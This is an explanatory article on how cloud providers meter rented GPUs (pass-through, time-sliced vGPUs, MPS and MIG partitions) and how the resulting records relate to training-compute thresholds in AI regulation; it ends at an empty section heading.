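# Measuring rented GPU use for AI regulation: whole, time-sliced and partitioned accelerators

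## What does a regulator want to measure when a training run is rented?

Cloud computing companies rent out the chips on which developers train and run AI models. A customer can rent a whole chip, a share of its time, or a physical part of it, and the company bills by the hour. Governments have also taken an interest in these hours since 2023, because some laws and proposals attach duties to AI models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company's records are one of the few sources of evidence about how many operations the training took that do not come from the developer, but how useful they are depends on what the company measures.

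### Training runs and rented chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a particular architecture. In a *training run*, a computer passes data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which developers run on *accelerators*, chips built to do such arithmetic in parallel. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). The H100, which the chip designer NVIDIA announced in 2022, is often used as a standard for comparing them.

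One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers spread a single run over thousands. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, describes a run on up to 16,384 H100s. Each server held eight of them, with fast links inside the server and a fast network between servers.

Meta used its own cluster. Many other developers rent, usually through *infrastructure as a service*, in which the provider owns and maintains the building, servers and network, and the customer connects remotely and chooses what software to run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, found that providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours and reserved machines in units from days to months. A customer may rent a full machine or part of one.

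Three units are easy to confuse. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and a number of FLOP is a quantity of work. *FLOP/s* is a speed, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. An *accelerator-hour* is one physical accelerator of a stated type, allocated to a customer for one hour, whether the chip is busy or idle. Accelerator-hours and a chip's maximum FLOP/s are not enough to work out how many FLOP a customer used, just as a car hire firm can't work out how far a customer drove from the length of the hire and the car's top speed.

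Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use an A100, the H100's predecessor, to show how FLOP/s relates to total FLOP. The chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP over a week. This calculation assumes that the chip runs at top speed all week, which no real training run achieves, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that they have simplified.

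### Why regulators count operations

A model's *training compute* is the number of operations used to train it. Some rules set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which duties apply. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting above 10²⁶ operations.

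Heim and Koessler base their case for using training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, as a proxy for risk on scaling laws, the observation that a model's error falls predictably as training compute grows. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capable models can do more harm if they fail or someone misuses them. A developer can also estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model yet to test for capability. Training compute tracks cost as well, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

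Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a rough proxy for risk, since some models trained with little compute are dangerous and some trained with a great deal are not. As algorithms improve, models need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to more capable models. Hooker, a critic to whom they respond, argued in 2024 that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, then choosing safety measures based on evaluations of the model.

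They also argue that an outside party, such as a cloud provider, could verify the amount of compute without learning the developer's secrets. If they are right, a regulator need not take the developer's word for it. Of the advantages they list, this one matters most for rented training, but it also depends most on the details of how a provider rents and meters its chips.

### Converting 10²⁶ FLOP into H100-hours

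Converting a compute threshold into GPU-hours, which a provider can bill for, requires the chip's peak speed, and two figures are commonly given for the H100. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, which doubles the standard rate by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in the model (NVIDIA, 2022). Large training runs normally use dense arithmetic, which doesn't exploit these zeros, so the relevant peak is half as high, at 989 trillion FLOP/s. NVIDIA uses this number in its instructions for benchmarking the training of Llama 3.1. It is also consistent with Meta's results, which give 430 trillion FLOP/s per GPU as 43% of peak, implying a peak of about 1,000 trillion. Using the product page's figure instead would halve the estimated number of GPU-hours in a training run.

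No run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. *Utilisation* is the share of peak operations that the chips actually perform over the same time. (Monitoring tools display something they call "GPU utilisation", which is a different quantity.) With 34%, the value that Heim and colleagues assume in an example of their own, the conversion runs as follows:

- 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.34 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per accelerator-hour
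- 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 83 million accelerator-hours
- 83 million ÷ 2,160 hours ≈ 38,000 H100s for 90 days

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth of this, about 3,800 H100s over the same 90 days. These estimates depend on the assumed utilisation and arithmetic precision. At 40% utilisation, near the middle of Meta's range of 38–43%, the larger run takes about 70 million accelerator-hours instead of 83 million. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic changes the accelerator's peak throughput.

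### Four quantities

The conversion implicitly replaces one kind of quantity with another. Discussions of compute thresholds often do the same, using the word "compute" for all of these quantities.

*Capacity available* is the speed of the existing hardware, regardless of who uses it. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, but pre-training Llama 3 used at most about 16,000 of them. A rule can target this capacity directly, as Executive Order 14110 did with a separate reporting requirement for clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. Heim and Koessler distinguish this requirement from training thresholds because a cluster can exceed that speed without anyone training anything on it.

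*Capacity allocated* is the number of accelerator-hours a customer has rented. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute budget" for the computing power of a rented cluster multiplied by the time the customer has it. The customer can use this budget for one large training run, for many small ones, or to serve a finished model to users, or can leave it unused.

*Operations performed* are the calculations the chips carried out during the rental. This count excludes idle hours but includes failed experiments, since the chips did those calculations even if the developer later discarded the run.

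A training threshold applies to the *operations that went into one model*. These are fewer than the operations performed, sometimes even within a single successful run. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 accelerators with a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and a model utilisation of 46.2%, which means the chips performed about a quarter more operations than the model's mathematics required. Such a surplus usually comes from recomputing intermediate results that the software had discarded to save memory.

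Where one model's training begins and ends depends partly on the definition. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the EU AI Act includes pre-training, which is the main run on a large dataset, as well as later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and, leaving aside one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew. That reason has weakened because developers have since begun to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Including synthetic data also makes training harder to measure from outside, because generating the data means running a finished model, which may look to the provider like ordinary service to users.

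The four quantities can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a developer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days from a provider whose cluster has 20,000. The rented chips average 34% utilisation, and a quarter of their operations go to abandoned experiments and to serving an older model.

| Quantity | Natural unit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity available | FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ at peak |
| Capacity allocated | accelerator-hours | 720,000 (at peak speed, 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
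| Operations performed | FLOP | 8.7 × 10²³ |
| Operations that went into one model | FLOP | 6.5 × 10²³ |

A regulator who took the allocated capacity at peak speed for the model's training compute would overstate it almost fourfold.

### What the developer knows and what the provider knows

The developer can calculate its model's training compute without measuring chip use. It knows the model's architecture and how many tokens (pieces of words) it passed through the model, and these determine the number of floating-point operations (FLOP). NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. A trillion tokens therefore take about 2.65 × 10²⁴ FLOP on any hardware.

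The provider has neither the architecture nor the token count because, as Heim and colleagues describe it, providers typically cannot, by design, inspect or keep a customer's code and data. They do have the customer's name and payment details, the type and number of machines, and the hours rented. They also collect readings of power and network traffic, and some record the activity of individual chips. Heim and colleagues judge the billing record of hardware and hours highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, but a customer can fake much of the identifying information.

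Billed hours measure the GPU capacity allocated to a customer. To calculate the operations performed, the provider also needs the utilisation, and to calculate the operations that went into one model, it needs to know which work belonged to that model. Egan and Heim (2023) therefore seem too quick to argue that providers, because they bill by the hour, can readily identify the accumulated FLOP. In their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an early proposal to have cloud companies check who their largest customers are, they also concede that it is not always clear whether a customer is training a model or running one.

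Extrapolated from 50 steps, NVIDIA's benchmark implies that training on a trillion tokens would occupy 576 H100s for 98 days, or about 1.36 million accelerator-hours. A provider that multiplied those hours by the H100's peak speed would estimate 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the developer's figure of 2.65 × 10²⁴. If the provider assumed 34% utilisation, it would estimate 1.6 × 10²⁴, nearly 40% too low, because this run reaches about 55%.

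The most useful thing a provider can report without seeing a customer's work is the customer's total compute. Heim and colleagues point out that this total is an upper bound for any single workload, known or unknown. A customer whose total stays under a threshold therefore cannot have run an above-threshold training job on those machines. The argument is sound if the total is calculated from the GPUs' peak speed, since an assumed average can be lower than the speed the customer achieved. The bound also covers only the hours in that provider's records for that customer, and a developer may have other accounts.

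The regulator wants a number that the developer can calculate but the provider can only estimate within a range. Heim and colleagues propose using both parties' records. The developer declares what it did with its rented machines, for instance that it trained several small models and no large one, and the provider checks whether its usage records are consistent with that.

### When the bill shows part of a GPU

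All of this assumes that the bill lists whole H100s. If it instead lists 7,000 hours of one-seventh of an H100, dividing by seven gives 1,000 accelerator-hours, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP at 34% utilisation.

When a provider bills for a seventh of an H100, the fraction could refer to a share of time, a share of the hardware, or only a price, so it may not represent a fixed amount of computing. If customers take turns on the chip, each may have all of its processors during a turn, and the length of the turns may depend on who else is waiting. If the provider has partitioned the chip, each customer has particular processors and a particular part of the memory around the clock. NVIDIA allows up to seven such partitions on an H100, with 10 gigabytes of memory each. These are not exact sevenths of the chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and 132 streaming multiprocessors (its repeated processing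 blocks), a number that does not divide evenly by seven.

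## How do pass-through and time slicing give a customer a GPU?

Cloud providers usually run several customers' systems on one server. A *hypervisor*, a layer of software beneath those systems, divides the server (the *host*) into *virtual machines* (the *guests*), each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The provider can give a guest a whole GPU (*pass-through*) or let several guests take turns on the same one (*time slicing*). An hour of pass-through is one accelerator-hour. An hour on a time-sliced GPU can be anything from a small fraction of an accelerator-hour to nearly a whole one, and the limits depend on the scheduling setting the provider chooses.

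### Handing over a whole GPU

An operating system controls a GPU through a *driver*, a program for that type of device. In pass-through, the host's driver gives up the GPU and a driver inside the guest takes over. NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through* sets out the steps for a Linux host that previously shared its GPUs:

1. The administrator makes sure that nothing on the host is using the GPU, then locks it. NVIDIA's own monitoring command counts as a use, so it has to stop too.
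2. The administrator detaches the GPU from the host's NVIDIA driver and attaches it to vfio-pci, a Linux driver for handing devices to guests.
3. The administrator adds the GPU's hardware address to the guest's configuration and starts the guest.
4. The customer or the provider installs NVIDIA's driver in the guest's operating system.

The guest uses an emulated display until its GPU driver loads, according to Red Hat's *GPU device passthrough*. That driver then has exclusive access to the GPU.

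This would be dangerous without further protection, because a GPU reads and writes the server's main memory without going through the central processor. A customer in control of a GPU could tell it to read another customer's memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* treats such access as the greatest risk to the integrity of the system. A piece of hardware between the devices and main memory, the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), provides the protection. The host gives the IOMMU a table of the addresses that the GPU may use, all in the guest's own memory. The IOMMU uses this table to translate the addresses in the GPU's requests, so the GPU cannot reach anything outside it.

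The IOMMU cannot always separate one device from another. Two devices behind the same bridge, for example, may be able to exchange data without going through the IOMMU, so Linux puts such devices in one group and allows the group only one owner. Linux also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, which the administrator must enable through a setting with "unsafe" in its name. A regulator who learns that a provider uses pass-through therefore knows that one guest has the GPU, but the isolation of that guest's memory still depends on how the provider has set up the server.

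Pass-through is the easy case for metering. NVIDIA's software can't pass a GPU through to one virtual machine while sharing it among others. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes how the platform binds particular GPUs to a virtual machine for as long as the machine runs. The provider also can't move the running work to another server, because pass-through doesn't support live migration (NVIDIA, *Known Limitations*). A provider's record can therefore name one customer, one physical chip, a start time and an end time. But because the virtual machine has exclusive use of the GPU, the host's monitoring tools can't track its activity, so the record shows exactly how much capacity was allocated but not how many operations were performed.

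### What neighbours still share

A customer with four passed-through GPUs may share an eight-GPU server with another customer who has the other four. Each customer has sole use of the processors and memory on its own GPUs. But NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, joins some of them in fixed pairs, and NVIDIA requires the provider to assign all directly linked GPUs to the same guest.

NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX servers instead connect every GPU to every other through switch chips called NVSwitches. To split such a server between guests, the provider has to partition the switches with a program called Fabric Manager. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)* describes an arrangement in which a separate service machine controls the switches, and the customers' machines get their GPUs but cannot see the switches. NVIDIA's *nvlink partition management* adds that each link belongs to one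 tenant and each GPU to only one partition at a time. Changing the partitions disrupts running work, so NVIDIA advises operators to do this during a maintenance window.

The two customers still share the server's power supply and cooling, and the data centre's network. This doesn't change the number of accelerator-hours either has rented, but it can affect how much work they get done. If the network is busy, a customer's chips may wait longer for data and perform fewer operations per hour. Sharing a server also limits what a provider can infer from outside, since a power reading for the whole server covers both customers.

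In a *bare-metal* rental, the customer gets the whole server without a hypervisor. NVIDIA uses the term "bare-metal deployment" when the GPU driver runs directly on the physical host. Because the server has only one customer, readings for it reflect only that customer's use, although everyone in the building shares its power and network. The provider loses the software layer it would otherwise have beneath the customer's operating system.

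Allocated capacity is counted the same way for bare metal and pass-through. Eight GPUs for an hour are eight accelerator-hours in both. A regulator also has little reason to apply a discount for virtualisation. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a guest with direct access to a device can use bare-metal drivers and gets much lower latency and higher bandwidth than it would without that access.

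### Taking turns on one GPU

With time slicing, the hypervisor offers each guest a *virtual GPU*, or vGPU, which the guest's software treats as its own GPU. When the provider creates a vGPU, NVIDIA's software reserves a fixed amount of the physical GPU's memory for it until the provider destroys it. Hardware protects each guest's memory from the other guests. The guests take turns using the GPU's processors. Each guest has all of them during its turn, then the scheduler interrupts its work and starts the next guest's.

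Under time slicing, a guest with a quarter of the memory keeps that quarter all day but is never assigned a particular quarter of the processors. NVIDIA recommends time slicing for lighter work, such as running small models for users, preparing data, and developing and testing a model before a large training run.

The turns are very short. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* gives two defaults, which apply when the provider has chosen one of the two stricter schedulers:

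- about 2 milliseconds, or 480 turns a second, with few vGPUs on the chip
- about 1 millisecond, or 960 turns a second, with many

The groups divide at eight vGPUs, but the guide puts exactly eight in the first group in one place and in the second group in another. An administrator can also set the frequency from 63 to 960 turns a second, so the longest turn is about 16 milliseconds. Longer turns get more computing done because the GPU switches between guests less often, while shorter turns suit programs that need a quick response. Administrators have been unable to turn off the strict rotation between guests since release 20.0, according to NVIDIA's *Updates by Release*, which lists releases up to 20.3.

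A guest's work sometimes runs past the end of its turn. The scheduler keeps a running total of each guest's overruns and shortens its next turn by a fraction of that total, one thirty-third by default. In a sample log in NVIDIA's guide, three vGPUs share a GPU equally, and after each has run for about 79 seconds, their running times differ by at most around 4 milliseconds, or 0.005%. This is only one log, but errors of that size would not matter for any compute threshold. Any large error in the shares would come from the rule for dividing the time, not from imprecise timing by the scheduler.

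### Three rules for dividing the time

NVIDIA's software has three schedulers, and they differ mainly in what happens to the time that a neighbour doesn't use.

*Best effort*, the default scheduler, gives each guest a turn but skips any guest with nothing to run, so busy guests get the time that idle guests leave. NVIDIA's *Scheduling Policies* warns that this scheduler does not guarantee any guest a minimum amount of GPU time. The scheduler also doesn't cap a guest's share.

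*Equal share* divides the time equally among the vGPUs running on the chip. According to NVIDIA's *vGPU Features*, a guest with nothing to run keeps its turn, and the GPU sits idle until the turn ends. But if the guest shuts down, the remaining guests divide its time between them.

*Fixed share* sets each vGPU's fraction of the processing time according to its type. In NVIDIA's example, an L4, a smaller data-centre GPU, has four L4-6Q vGPUs. Each gets 25% of the processing time whether the other three are busy, idle or switched off.

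Even when the share is fixed, a regulator can't always work it out from the product's name. The "6" in L4-6Q stands for 6 gigabytes of memory, and the fraction of processing time depends on how the provider has configured the chip. In NVIDIA's example for another GPU, the A10, an A10-8Q vGPU gets a third of the time if all the vGPUs on the chip are the same size, because three fit. If the provider has set the chip to accept different sizes and puts an A10-8Q next to a smaller A10-4Q, the A10-8Q gets half. To calculate accelerator-hours from a list of vGPU types and hours, a regulator would also need to know whether each chip was set to accept different sizes. In this example, that setting raises the A10-8Q's accelerator-hours by 50%.

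### Four tenants on one H100

Suppose that four tenants, A to D, each rent a vGPU with a quarter of the memory of one H100 for an hour, and that the chip has room for exactly four of this type. Tenant A has enough work to fill the hour. How much GPU time A gets depends on the scheduler and on the other three:

| What B, C and D do | A's time under best effort | Under equal share | Under fixed share |
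|---|---|---|---|
| All three are busy | about 15 minutes, without a guarantee | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All three are switched on but idle | nearly 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| One is idle, two are switched off | nearly 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All three are switched off | nearly 60 minutes | nearly 60 minutes | 15 minutes |

At its peak speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform at most 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 15 minutes and 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 60 minutes. At lower speeds, it still performs four times as much computation in 60 minutes as in 15 if utilisation is the same in both periods.

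If A has a quarter of a GPU under fixed share, the provider can multiply the hours by 0.25 to get a ceiling on A's accelerator-hours, without knowing anything about B, C and D. Over a 30-day month of 720 hours, the ceiling is 180 accelerator-hours. A may have used less if it left some of its turns empty, but it can't have used more, apart from tiny overruns that the scheduler corrects.

Under best effort, the same words specify only the amount of memory and perhaps the price. A may have had up to 720 accelerator-hours that month. A report of 180 would rest on an assumption about how busy the neighbours were, and if they were mostly idle, it would be too low by a factor of almost four.

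Equal share falls in between. The fraction changes whenever a neighbour starts or stops, but the provider knows when each vGPU ran, so it can reconstruct the fraction. If B, C and D all ran for the first half of the month and were all off for the second, A's ceiling is 90 accelerator-hours for the first half and 360 for the second, or 450 in total. This calculation needs the records of all four tenants, which a bill for A alone won't contain.

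Best-effort scheduling makes it uncertain which tenant used the time, but it doesn't change the limit on the chip's total use. Under any scheduler, four tenants together can use at most 720 accelerator-hours of one H100 in 720 hours, so four quarter-shares on four bills correctly add up to one GPU. If a single customer rents all four vGPUs, the provider can therefore count them as one whole GPU, which is the correct upper limit on that customer's use.

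When a customer has only one of the four quarters, the provider has to decide what the figure is for. For an upper bound on any one training run, the provider must count each quarter under best effort as a full H100. Counting all four tenants this way gives 2,880 accelerator-hours for a chip that supplied 720. This is acceptable for ruling out a large run but useless for estimating how much any tenant used.

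How much this matters probably depends on the customer's size. A customer with a few vGPUs could easily have idle neighbours for weeks. One that wanted thousands of H100s' worth of spare time would need idle neighbours on thousands of chips at once, and it could not control when they resumed work. That would badly suit a large training run whose parts must keep pace with each other. Still, a fourfold error could move a customer across a threshold. The provider can avoid the error by choosing fixed share, though this leaves unused time idle.

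The bill doesn't record how many turns the customer got, because even a one-second billing unit contains 480 turns at the longer default turn length. It records how long the customer held the vGPU, which is the right measure for the memory, since the memory stayed reserved throughout.

A virtual machine with a vGPU, unlike one with a passed-through GPU, can move to another server while it runs, provided that the new server has the same type of GPU. One rental may therefore appear in the records of several chips. NVIDIA also allows up to 16 vGPUs in one virtual machine, and these can come from different physical GPUs, so counting the virtual machines that a customer rents does not reveal how many chips they use.

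### Time slicing between containers

Many AI programs run in *containers*, which are lighter than virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but shares the operating system's core with other containers on the same machine. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, and products based on it can also time-slice a GPU between containers, though with weaker separation than virtual machines provide.

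Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* describes time slicing in OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for AI workloads. An administrator sets the number of slices, or "replicas", in a configuration file. Red Hat's example uses four replicas on a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU. The workloads take turns on the GPU's processors but share its memory without strict isolation, so if one uses too much, the others may run out.

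The number four in that file doesn't correspond to any division of the hardware. The administrator can change it to eight without altering the GPU, and each slice will then get a smaller share when all of them are busy. Because the example configuration gives the slices the resource name `nvidia.com/gpu`, a tally of the GPUs that the container system has handed out could overcount, coming to four on a server with one T4. Anyone counting accelerator-hours this way would have to divide by the number of replicas, which is set on the cluster and not in the customer's request.

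Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for managing shared GPU clusters, lets users request a fraction of a GPU. The fraction always applies to memory, but it applies to processing time only under some settings. In an example from NVIDIA's *GPU Time-Slicing*, one workload requests 25% of a GPU and another requests 75%, but under NVIDIA's default time slicing each gets half of the processing time. Treating the requests as shares of computing would understate the first workload's share by half and overstate the second's by half.

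Run:ai has its own time slicing to correct this. It divides time into 5-second cycles and gives out turns of 250 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long as the default vGPU turn. A workload that requests half a GPU gets 2.5 seconds of each cycle. In "strict" mode the requested fraction is a ceiling, as it is under fixed share. In "fair" mode it is a guaranteed minimum, and a busy workload can take up to the whole GPU when others are idle. If the user requests an amount of memory instead of a fraction, the workload may get anything from very little processing time to all of it in either mode.

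Unlike best effort, which sets neither a minimum nor a maximum share of GPU time, "fair" mode guarantees a minimum. A provider therefore knows that a workload assigned half a GPU, if it always had work to do, got between half and all of the GPU's time. This range is narrower, but a regulator who wants to rule out a large training run needs the maximum, which is still a whole GPU.

### Running side by side

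In all of these arrangements, the GPU runs work for one customer or program at a time. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead lets several programs use the processors at once. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* describes MPS as a way for cooperating programs to share a GPU. Each program sends its work to the GPU through a shared server process. MPS is useful when one program is too small to keep the chip busy, because others can use the idle processors.

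According to Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*, an administrator can limit each program's memory and the percentage of the GPU's threads that it may use. Threads are small streams of calculation that a GPU runs in parallel. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that a thread limit does not reserve any part of the GPU. Two programs may run on the same streaming multiprocessor, and a program with a 25% limit may get less than that if the others are busy.

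The limits on each program's share of the GPU's threads needn't add up to 100%. NVIDIA suggests giving each program twice an equal share, because an equal split can waste capacity. With four programs, each would have a limit of 50%, and the limits would add up to 200%. Each limit is a valid ceiling for its own program, but adding them up to measure the whole chip's use would give twice the true maximum.

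MPS also separates programs only partially. Each program has its own protected range of GPU memory addresses, but a fatal error in one brings down every program on the same GPU. The error can also affect a second GPU if some program is using both. By default, all the programs must belong to the same user. A provider could use a mode that accepts several users, but this gives up isolation between them, which makes MPS a poor way to share a GPU between customers who don't trust each other.

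Under MPS, monitoring tools also attribute all the programs' work to the shared server process, so they can show how busy the GPU was but not which program was using it. This doesn't affect the count of allocated capacity when all the programs belong to one customer. A customer that rents a whole GPU for an hour and runs four programs on it has rented one accelerator-hour, however the programs share it.

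## How is a GPU partitioned in hardware, and do the parts add up to the whole?

Under time slicing and MPS, several customers or programs use the same pool of processors. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead divides the chip into *hardware partitions*, each with its own processors, cache and memory. A customer gets the same resources however busy the other partitions are, so a partition is easier to meter than a share of time.

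The partitions don't always add up to the whole chip. Seven of the smallest partitions on an H100 contain 112 of its 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The listed fractions are also unreliable. NVIDIA's tables list two H100 partition types as having one-seventh of the SMs each, but one has 16 SMs and the other has 26.

### Slices and instances

MIG first appeared in the A100's generation of chips. In its user guide to the feature, NVIDIA (2025) describes a partition as a combination of two kinds of slice:

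- A *compute slice* is roughly one-seventh of the SMs available in MIG mode.
- A *memory slice* is roughly one-eighth of the GPU's memory, with the same share of its bandwidth and cache.

A *GPU instance* is a partition that combines some of each. Administrators can't mix slices freely, because NVIDIA's driver offers a fixed list of combinations, or *profiles*. To partition a GPU, the administrator takes three steps:

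1. Switch on MIG mode for the GPU.
2. Create one or more GPU instances, choosing a profile for each.
3. Create at least one *compute instance* inside each GPU instance. No program can run there until this exists.

By default, a compute instance takes all the compute slices of its GPU instance, but the administrator can create several smaller compute instances instead. Each has its own SMs, but they share the GPU instance's memory and other hardware, such as the engines that copy data.

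A profile's name gives the number of compute slices and the amount of memory, so 3g.40gb is a GPU instance with three compute slices and 40 gigabytes. An administrator can divide it further into compute instances. One called 1c.3g.40gb has one of the three compute slices and shares the 40 gigabytes with the other compute instances. The ending "+me" means the partition includes extra engines for images and video, which do not affect the arithmetic of training.

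Partitions with the same profile name can have different numbers of SMs on different GPU models. A 1g.10gb partition has 14 SMs on an A100 and 16 on the most common type of H100. The differences can be larger between product lines because the number of slices varies. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists a 1g.24gb partition as having one-seventh of the SMs on the 94-gigabyte H100 and one-quarter on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a newer chip for workstations and servers. According to NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*, the A100, H100, H200 and B200 allow up to seven partitions, the RTX PRO 6000 allows four and the RTX PRO 5000 allows two. A usage record therefore has to give the GPU model as well as the profile.

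The word "instance" is also confusing because cloud providers were already using it for the machines they rent out. *How to use the NVIDIA MIG technology on GPU Instances*, a guide from the French provider Scaleway, points out that Scaleway's "GPU Instance" is a rented machine, whereas NVIDIA uses the same term for a part of one chip. A report of 100 GPU instances could mean 100 machines, each with one or more whole GPUs, or as few as 15 GPUs cut into sevenths.

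### The H100's profiles

NVIDIA's tables give the nominal fraction of the chip in each profile. The actual SM counts come from nvidia-smi, a command for managing NVIDIA GPUs. The counts in the table below are from a page of technical notes, also titled *nvidia-smi*, that reproduces the command's output for an 80-gigabyte H100. *Enable Nvidia Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, a guide from the cloud provider SysEleven, has the same counts for the 94-gigabyte version.

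| Profile | Compute slices | Share of memory | SMs | Share of the 132 SMs | Most per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.10gb | 1 of 7 | 1/8 | 16 | 12% | 7 |
| 1g.20gb | 1 of 7 | 1/4 | 26 | 20% | 4 |
| 2g.20gb | 2 of 7 | 1/4 | 32 | 24% | 3 |
| 3g.40gb | 3 of 7 | 1/2 | 60 | 45% | 2 |
| 4g.40gb | 4 of 7 | 1/2 | 64 | 48% | 1 |
| 7g.80gb | 7 of 7 | all | 132 | 100% | 1 |

The A100, H200 and B200 have the same combinations of slices, named according to each GPU's memory. The counterpart of 3g.40gb is 3g.71gb on an H200 and 3g.90gb on a B200.

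The GPU has seven compute slices and eight memory slices, so a partition's share of compute can differ from its share of memory. A 3g.40gb partition has three-sevenths of the compute slices but half of the memory. Two of them take all the memory, so nobody can use the seventh compute slice. Seven 1g.10gb partitions take all the compute slices but leave one memory slice unused.

The 1g.20gb profile suits a program that needs more memory than the smallest partition offers. On this H100, it also has over 60% more SMs than a 1g.10gb, although its name suggests the same computing power. But on an A100, both versions of the single-slice profile have 14 SMs. Scaleway also shows 14 for both on the PCIe version of the H100, a plug-in card with 114 SMs. Its example session dates from August 2023, so the difference may come from the driver version as well as the chip.

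The slice count is misleading at the larger sizes too. A 4g.40gb has a third more compute slices than a 3g.40gb, but only four more SMs, or about 7%. Converting rented hours by the first digit of the profile name would greatly overstate the difference between them.

### Adding up the SMs

A whole A100 has 108 SMs. In MIG mode, each compute slice has 14, so seven slices have 98. The largest profile, 7g, also has 98, so switching on MIG leaves ten SMs unused even if one customer gets the entire GPU. *An Analysis of Collocation on GPUs for Deep Learning Training* (Robroek, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and Tözün, 2022) attributes this to the overhead of managing partitions.

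On the H100, by contrast, the 7g profile has all 132 SMs, and some become unavailable only when the administrator divides the chip into smaller partitions. Seven partitions of 16 SMs use 112, leaving 20, or 15% of the chip, unassigned. The fact that 132 doesn't divide evenly by seven can't fully explain this, because seven partitions of 18 would also fit.

How many SMs are missing depends on the layout. These totals come from adding up the SM counts in NVIDIA's listings:

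| Partitions on one GPU | SMs on an A100 (of 108) | SMs on an H100 (of 132) |
|---|---|---|
| One 7g | 98 (91%) | 132 (100%) |
| One 4g and one 3g | 98 (91%) | 124 (94%) |
| One 4g, one 2g and one 1g | 98 (91%) | 112 (85%) |
| Seven 1g | 98 (91%) | 112 (85%) |
| Two 3g | 84 (78%) | 120 (91%) |
| Four 1g with double memory | 56 (52%) | 104 (79%) |

Every compute slice on the A100 is the same size, so a regulator can add up slices to calculate how much of the GPU is in use, as long as it measures the total against the full 108 SMs. On the H100, the size of a slice varies. Two 3g partitions together have six slices and 120 SMs, while seven 1g partitions have seven slices but only 112 SMs.

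This changes the estimate for the bill of 7,000 hours of "one-seventh of an H100", which simple division put at 1,000 accelerator-hours. If the product is a 1g.10gb, the customer had 16 of 132 SMs, which makes 848 accelerator-hours. If it is a 1g.20gb, the figure is 1,379. At 34% utilisation, these come to about 1.0 × 10²¹ and 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10²¹ for simple division. Dividing by seven overestimates use of the 1g.10gb by 18%, which does little harm if the aim is an upper bound. But it underestimates use of the 1g.20gb by 27%, so it can't serve as an upper bound.

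A provider can avoid both errors by multiplying the hours by the partition's SMs and dividing by the number of SMs on the whole chip. This method doesn't require knowing about slices, but it assumes that all SMs run at the same clock speed. It also requires a reliable table of SM counts for each GPU model, and published listings contain mistakes. Scaleway's listing for the B300, a more recent NVIDIA chip with 148 SMs, gives the smallest partition 18 SMs, so seven make 126, or 85% of the chip. But it gives the 2g profile 70 SMs and allows three of them, which would take 210, more than the chip has. Comparing each row's total with the size of the chip would catch this error, though the safest source is the command's output on the provider's own machines.

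AMD's MI300X, a competitor to the H100, has fewer of these problems. It has eight compute chiplets, each with 38 compute units (AMD's counterpart of SMs). An administrator can present the GPU to software as one device or as eight, one per chiplet, and a separate setting determines how the memory divides. The eight parts add up to the chip's full 304 compute units. They are all the same size, which makes them easier to count but gives the provider less choice than NVIDIA's mix of profiles.

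### Parts that nobody can rent

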